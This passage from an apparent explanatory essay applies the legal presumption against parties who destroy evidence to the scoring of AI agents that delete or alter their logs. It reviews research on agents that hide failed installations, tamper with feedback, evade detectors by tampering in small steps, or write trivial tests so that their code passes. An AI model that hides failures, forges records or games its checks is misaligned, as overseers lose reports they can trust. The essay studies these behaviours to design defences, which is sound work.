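| Loss | Is the evidence gone, and can anything replace it? | How to detect gaps and changes, and whether to keep another copy |
| State of mind | Was the loss deliberate, careless or accidental? | Whether to penalize every loss or only those the agent caused or intended |
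| Remedy | What should the factfinder presume? | Which part of the score to lower, and by how much |
| Rebuttal | Can the party disprove the presumption? | What evidence can restore the score |

The developer can define the duty before the task begins, for example by telling the agent not to change the tests, the timing log or its command history.

The remedy should match the loss, as it should in court. If the timing log is missing but the test results survive, the developer has reason to presume that the program is slow, but not that it gives wrong answers. To rebut the presumption, the developer or the agent could rerun and time the finished program. A rerun can't replace every record, though, because it shows how fast the program is but not whether the agent broke into another computer while writing it.

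A developer can ask what caused the loss instead of judging the agent's state of mind. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes training an agent in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that agents operate by writing code. If an episode broke off because the agent had written an endless loop or used up its own memory, it scored 0, like a wrong answer. If the server reported the fault as its own, the researchers dropped the episode. They call this method "a heuristic, not a proof", because an agent that can run any code might cause a fault that the server reports as its own.

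The same researchers used a harsher score when they trained an agent to fix bugs in real software. A patch (a proposed change to the code) that failed its tests scored 0, while an episode that crashed, ran out of time or produced no usable patch scored −0.2. They did this to separate wrong patches from episodes that left nothing to test, not to deter tampering, but it also means that an honest failure scores higher than a missing record.

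### Hiding a failed installation

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes what agents learn when the people judging them see only part of what happened. In one example, an agent installs the drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, software that lets programs use the card for calculations. The agent can also suppress error messages. If it does and the CUDA installation fails, the log is the same as if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers.

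| What happens after the drivers are in place | True value | What the log shows about CUDA |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | 11 | Success |
| The agent stops | 1 | Nothing |
| CUDA fails and the error is visible | −4 | An error |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides the error | −4 − r | Nothing |

Here r is the penalty for hiding, which reflects how much the evaluator dislikes a concealed failure. Suppose the evaluator sees a log that confirms only the drivers. The probability that the evaluator then gives to a hidden failure is p_H, and the probability that the agent simply stopped is 1 − p_H. The evaluator therefore values the silent log at

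p_H × (−4 − r) + (1 − p_H) × 1 = 1 − p_H × (5 + r)

A visible failure is worth −4. Hiding the error earns a better score than showing it if 1 − p_H × (5 + r) is greater than −4, which means that

p_H < 5 / (5 + r)

If r is 5, the agent learns to hide failures whenever the evaluator thinks a hidden failure is less than 50% likely. If r is 45, the threshold falls to 10%. The chance that CUDA installs doesn't affect the threshold, because when the installation succeeds, the log is the same with or without the suppressing instruction.

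The evaluator never catches the agent hiding anything, so the penalty affects the score only through the evaluator's suspicion. If r is 0, hiding a failure scores better than reporting it unless the evaluator is certain that a silent log conceals a failure. Even then, the silent log scores −4, the same as a failure reported honestly, so the agent gains nothing from honesty under this simplest form of the adverse inference.

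Lang and colleagues checked the formula by training simulated agents on the judgments of a simulated evaluator, and the behavior changed exactly where the formula predicted. The experiment used only a few possible episodes and an evaluator built to fit the theory, so it confirms the algebra but gives little evidence about how large a penalty a real language model would need.

### Too much suspicion

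Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing. An attempt is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5 on average, so the agent should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1. But if r is 1 and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure, stopping is worth 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. The agent then does better by openly attempting an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and their simulated agent learned to do it with these numbers.

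Reducing suspicion doesn't solve the problem, because if p_H is below 5/6, the threshold when r is 1, the agent attempts the installation and hides the likely failure. When CUDA has some chance of installing, but less than one in three, the agent won't learn to stop at any level of suspicion. The log is silent both when the agent honestly stops and when it hides an error, so the evaluator can't penalize one without penalizing the other. A developer could separate the two by requiring a log of every command, including commands that suppress errors. The log would then show whether the agent had stopped, and a gap would mean that something had gone wrong with the record.

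A suspicious evaluator can also make an agent waste effort proving its successes. In another example, installing Python is worth 1 and adding NumPy, a library for calculations, is worth 5 more. NumPy normally installs without leaving a message, but the agent can choose to produce a long, detailed log, which subtracts 1 because the evaluator has to read it. The agent learns to produce the long log if the evaluator thinks silence means success in only 10% of cases, but learns to skip NumPy and take credit for it anyway if the evaluator puts that figure at 90%.

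In theory, an evaluator who knew exactly how often the agent hid failures and reasoned perfectly from that rate would score the agent correctly on average. Lang and colleagues tried correcting the learning method to account for what the evaluator could not see. Given the evaluator's exact beliefs, the corrected method found the best behavior in three of four test cases, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid its failures because the evaluator's judgments were consistent with more than one set of preferences. Real evaluators' beliefs would be much harder to specify.

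### Agents that assume the worst

Another line of research makes the agent itself pessimistic. A Markov decision process is the standard model of learning from rewards, in which an agent observes its situation, acts and receives a reward. A monitored Markov decision process adds a monitor that determines whether the agent sees the reward. The reward counts towards the agent's goal even when the agent can't see it.

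*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows why ordinary learning methods can fail when rewards are hidden. In its example, an agent is in a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large coin further away. It can see what the coins are worth only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. Many methods encourage exploration by assuming that anything unfamiliar is valuable until experience shows otherwise. An agent using such a method keeps taking the nearby coin without pressing the button, so it never discovers that the coin is small. The paper's method sends the agent towards whatever it has tried least, so it eventually presses the button.

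Sometimes no amount of exploration will reveal a reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent choosing among three directions. The agent knows that one leads to a snake and another to gold bars. The third leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. After enough attempts, it assumes the third direction leads to a snake and takes the gold, even if the treasure is there. This choice is called minimax-optimal because it is the best one if every permanently hidden reward is as bad as it could be.

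An agent that is pessimistic too early may avoid rewards it could have learned about, so the algorithm also makes the agent look for every reward it can observe. The algorithm learned faster than Parisi and colleagues' method in more than four dozen benchmarks. Kazemipour and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the experience it needs to come close to minimax-optimal behavior.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested a simulated robot that waters eight plants. The robot gets a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 0.2 whenever it asks for monitoring. It asked constantly when the researchers counted hidden rewards as 0, but only while watering when they left hidden rewards out of training. A robot that learned to predict the rewards soon stopped asking and performed best. Because its predictions can be wrong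 in situations it has never seen monitored, the researchers also trained a cautious version that makes several predictions and plans for the worst one.

The robot that counted hidden rewards as 0 is the closest to an agent under the scoring rule, because it earned nothing for unseen work and gave up some reward to have someone watch. A developer worried about tampering might accept that loss.

In these models, though, the learner is pessimistic because it doesn't know its reward, whereas under the scoring rule the evaluator is pessimistic and the agent may know what it did. Once the agent in the corridor knows about the large coin, its best plan is to collect it without pressing the button. Pessimism about unknown rewards therefore gives an agent no reason to keep a monitor on once the agent has learned what earns reward. Kazemipour and colleagues also assume that the monitor shows either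 the true reward or nothing, which rules out forged records.

### A failing agent has little to lose

If a missing record and an honest failure get the same score, an agent about to fail, like a party certain to lose in court, risks nothing by deleting its results.

Some training methods make this worse. They run several attempts at the same task and make the agent more likely to repeat those that score above the group's average. If every attempt scores 0, the agent learns nothing from the task. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), an account of training coding agents, reports that 35% of attempts in the first part of one run belonged to groups in which every attempt failed. If the agent had tampered with its record in one of those attempts and scored 0, training would not have discouraged the tampering. A score of −0.2 would have put that attempt below the others in its group.

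The size of the gap between the scores for honest failure and detected tampering matters too. Suppose success and undetected tampering both score 1, and honest failure scores 0. A score of −0.2 for detected tampering deters a failing agent only if the developer detects tampering more than 83% of the time. A score of −1 lowers that threshold to 50%.

Larger penalties have side effects, because an agent may find another way to avoid them. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits to users' code, and at one point it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues explain that Cursor could not penalize it for code it had not written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

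Scoring tampering below honest failure is useful in training but misleading in an evaluation. People want an evaluation to show what the agent can do, and this score combines ability and honesty in one number. An evaluator can instead count tampered episodes as failures and report how often the agent tampered. This is easier to interpret, but it may underestimate an agent that could have done the task honestly.

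Penalizing only the tampering that a developer detects may also train the agent to tamper undetectably, and researchers have seen agents learn to evade detectors in experiments. The scoring rule helps a little because it requires only a gap in the record, not proof of who made it or how, so it still applies when an agent deletes a log more skilfully. But a convincing forgery fills the gap, and a harsher score makes forgery more valuable to the agent, just as a heavier fine gives people more reason to hide their tampering.

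### Accidents and intent

Records often disappear because of faults in the computers that run the training. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) found that about 16% of a sample of early attempts had at least one failure traced to the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent works. Timeouts alone spoiled 6% to 7% of all attempts, but the share fell below 1% after engineers reduced the load on the disks.

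A developer who penalizes all these losses also penalizes the agent for faults it did not cause. When faults affect every kind of attempt equally, the penalty adds noise but doesn't favor any behavior. But faults have more time to occur in a long attempt than in a short one, so a strict rule might teach an agent to give up early.

Dropping every incomplete episode isn't safe either, as Composer's broken tool calls show, and it can leave too little to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run that excluded every attempt cut off at the length limit. Many of the good attempts were long, so this removed most of the data and the agent stopped improving. Raising the limit so those attempts could finish fixed the problem.

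A narrower exception works better. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes excluding episodes where the container, the packaged software environment for a task, failed. A container failure at startup is the easiest to excuse because the agent has not yet done anything. For later faults, the developer can repeat the episode and check whether the excused losses are concentrated in tasks the agent usually fails. Composer's broken calls would probably have shown this pattern.

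How well these exceptions are drawn may matter a great deal. *Explore More, Drift Less* made its servers more reliable and began dropping episodes with server faults. Similar agents had completed about 47% of their tasks before these changes, and comparable methods completed 73% to 74% afterwards. The paper did not count the dropped episodes, so it could not show how much of the gain came from excusing faults and how much from preventing them.

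It is even harder to show that an agent meant to mislead anyone. Courts use intent to guess what the lost evidence contained, but a developer can often check directly by keeping hidden copies of the logs for some episodes and reading the copies of those the agent deleted. If the deleted logs are no worse than the others, the developer has no basis for inferring failure from deletion. If nearly all of them record failures, the developer can presume failure when a deleted log has no copy, without knowing why the agent deleted it. Intent still matters in deciding whether to trust the agent with more important work.

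### Calculations and dispositions

A legal sanction can deter a manager who has never shredded anything, because he can read about a fine and decide that shredding isn't worth the risk. Training shapes an agent's dispositions mostly through what happens in its own episodes, so a penalty for tampering teaches it little if it never tampers during training. It may first be tempted to tamper later, in a harder task.

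The difference can also favor training. A manager who is sure of not being caught has no reason to fear the fine, whereas an agent that has learned to leave its logs alone may continue to do so when nobody is scoring it. But the agent may have learned only to leave one particular log alone, or to tamper only when the developer can't tell. A developer can test for these failures with records and opportunities to tamper that did not appear in training.

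The contrast isn't complete, because a capable model can also respond to information in its instructions, as Fable 5.2 did when it learned that its task came from a benchmark. Telling an agent about the scoring rule might therefore change its behavior without any training, but perhaps only if the agent believes someone will apply the rule.

### Records the agent cannot reach

If the developer has a copy of the record that the agent can't change, the developer usually doesn't need to presume anything. Arctic-SWE removed the test-running program while the agent was working and restored it before grading. It also deleted the correct fix from the project's history so the agent could not copy it.

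Logs are harder to protect, because a log can be authentic and still be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) explains that a digital signature shows who supplied an entry, while a hash chain gives each entry a code calculated from the entry before it, so a later change breaks the chain. Neither reveals an action that was never logged. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into agents' records. A hash chain on the log kept by the software that runs the agent flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The sample is small, but the result is unsurprising.

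*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that outside records could come from logs kept by both the deployer and the companies whose tools an agent uses. If an agent leaves an email out of its own log, the email provider's records would still show it.

An outside log can still be misleading if the agent wrote the account in it. The grading program also needs protection. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes sandbox settings that sometimes overrode the ones the grading programs relied on, producing wrong results. That was an accident, but an agent able to change those settings could cause the same errors on purpose.

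Outside records are a better first defence than the scoring rule because they make deletion pointless even for an agent that is certain to fail. They take up storage and may contain private data, so a developer may not want to copy everything. The rule is most useful for the remaining records, which the agent can still alter or delete.

### Separating feedback from actions

A developer can also change how an agent learns, so that it gains nothing by tampering. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes that at each step the agent draw two actions independently from the same probability distribution, take one, and ask a supervisor to rate the other. Training then uses the rating to change how likely the agent is to choose the rated action.

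Suppose an agent is equally likely to work or to tamper, and the supervisor rates working 1 and tampering 0. Tampering adds 10 to the next recorded rating. In ordinary training, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so the agent learns to tamper. If the action the agent takes and the action the supervisor rates are chosen separately, the agent tampers half the time whichever action is being rated, so both ratings rise by 5 on average. Working then earns 6 and tampering earns 5, the same difference of 1 as with honest records.

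In general, the recorded rating is δ(k) + c, where δ(k) is the supervisor's true rating of action k and c is the corruption caused by the action the agent took. Because the agent chooses the action it takes independently of k, c has the same average for every k and cancels out when training compares the ratings of different actions.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The system stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push. "Return" in the table is the average reward for apples actually collected.

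| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards and a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Separate actions, Q-learning version | 12% | 11.9 |
| Separate actions, policy-gradient version | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |
| Feedback the agent could not alter and a penalty for detected tampering | 2% | 14.4 |

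The tampering detector had caught all tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. But the agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector's cutoff. The difference between 78% and 84% means little, because the rate for ordinary training varied by about 20% between runs. The penalty did not reduce tampering when the agent could gain from it. When the feedback was secure, the penalty reduced the remaining disturbances of the blocks, many of them presumably accidental, from 6% to 2%. This suggests combining the scoring rule with other protections.

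The proof for separating the actions assumes that tampering changes every rating by the same amount, so it fails if an agent can raise only the ratings of its own tampering or replace every rating with the same number. The supervisor also has to rate actions that the agent never took, without seeing their results. A program trained on the true rewards did this in the experiment, but people would find it much harder. Uesato and colleagues also leave open whether an agent trained this way might still tamper in new situations.

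The later paper *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the requirement to rate an action that the agent did not take. It rewards each step without counting any reward the step leads to later. To make the agent plan ahead, an overseer adds a rating based on how useful the step seems for the future, not on the actual outcome. The agent then gains nothing by corrupting a record now to get a better score later.

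In one experiment with MONA, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so trivial code could pass them. The model trained with MONA scored lower during training but did much better on independent tests.

MONA doesn't prevent tampering that takes only one step, such as a false statement to the overseer. It may also prevent an agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. For that reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. Developers who decide against MONA for the same reason still need a way to score a damaged record.

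### Who should bear the inference

Lowering an episode's score affects the agent only if someone trains it on that score. Otherwise, the score changes only what people think of the agent. An inference against the developer or the operator (the organization that uses the agent) has more practical effect because they can lose customers, lawsuits or permission to run the system.

The law's emphasis on control suggests a way to choose among them. If an agent deletes a log it was told to keep, its score should fall. If the developer's own server loses the log, lowering the score teaches the agent nothing useful, but outsiders may still have reason to presume against the developer. If a developer tells a hospital that its agent passed a safety test but can't produce the log, the hospital should give no credit for the test, whatever happened to the log. Otherwise, a developer could run ten tests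 and lose the records of the ones the agent failed.

Both inferences can apply to the same episode. If an agent deletes the only copy of a log, a low score discourages the agent from doing it again, and a presumption against the developer encourages keeping a second copy. Penalizing only the agent would leave the developer with little reason to change the design that made the deletion possible.

After deployment, the operator often decides what the agent can change and how long to keep the logs. If the operator gave the agent permission to edit them, the inference should count against the operator. If the product allows such edits and the operator can't prevent them, it should count against the developer. The EU's AI Act will divide the duty to keep logs between these two parties, but ComplexDiscovery, a publication on legal technology, points out that lawsuits and audits can arise before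 those duties begin.

An American court would have trouble applying Rule 37(e)(2) to an operator whose agent deleted a log. An agent that deletes a log to get a better score doesn't intend to deprive anyone of evidence in a lawsuit, and the operator may not have known about the deletion. The plaintiff could more easily argue that the operator failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the log, because it let the agent edit the only copy. That failure could support measures to repair the harm, but not a presumption that the log was unfavorable.

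Investigators also need to know who wrote each part of the record. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that an agent may help create the evidence later used to investigate it. An operator can help investigators tell the sources apart by labeling the entries the agent wrote and storing them separately from those other systems recorded automatically.
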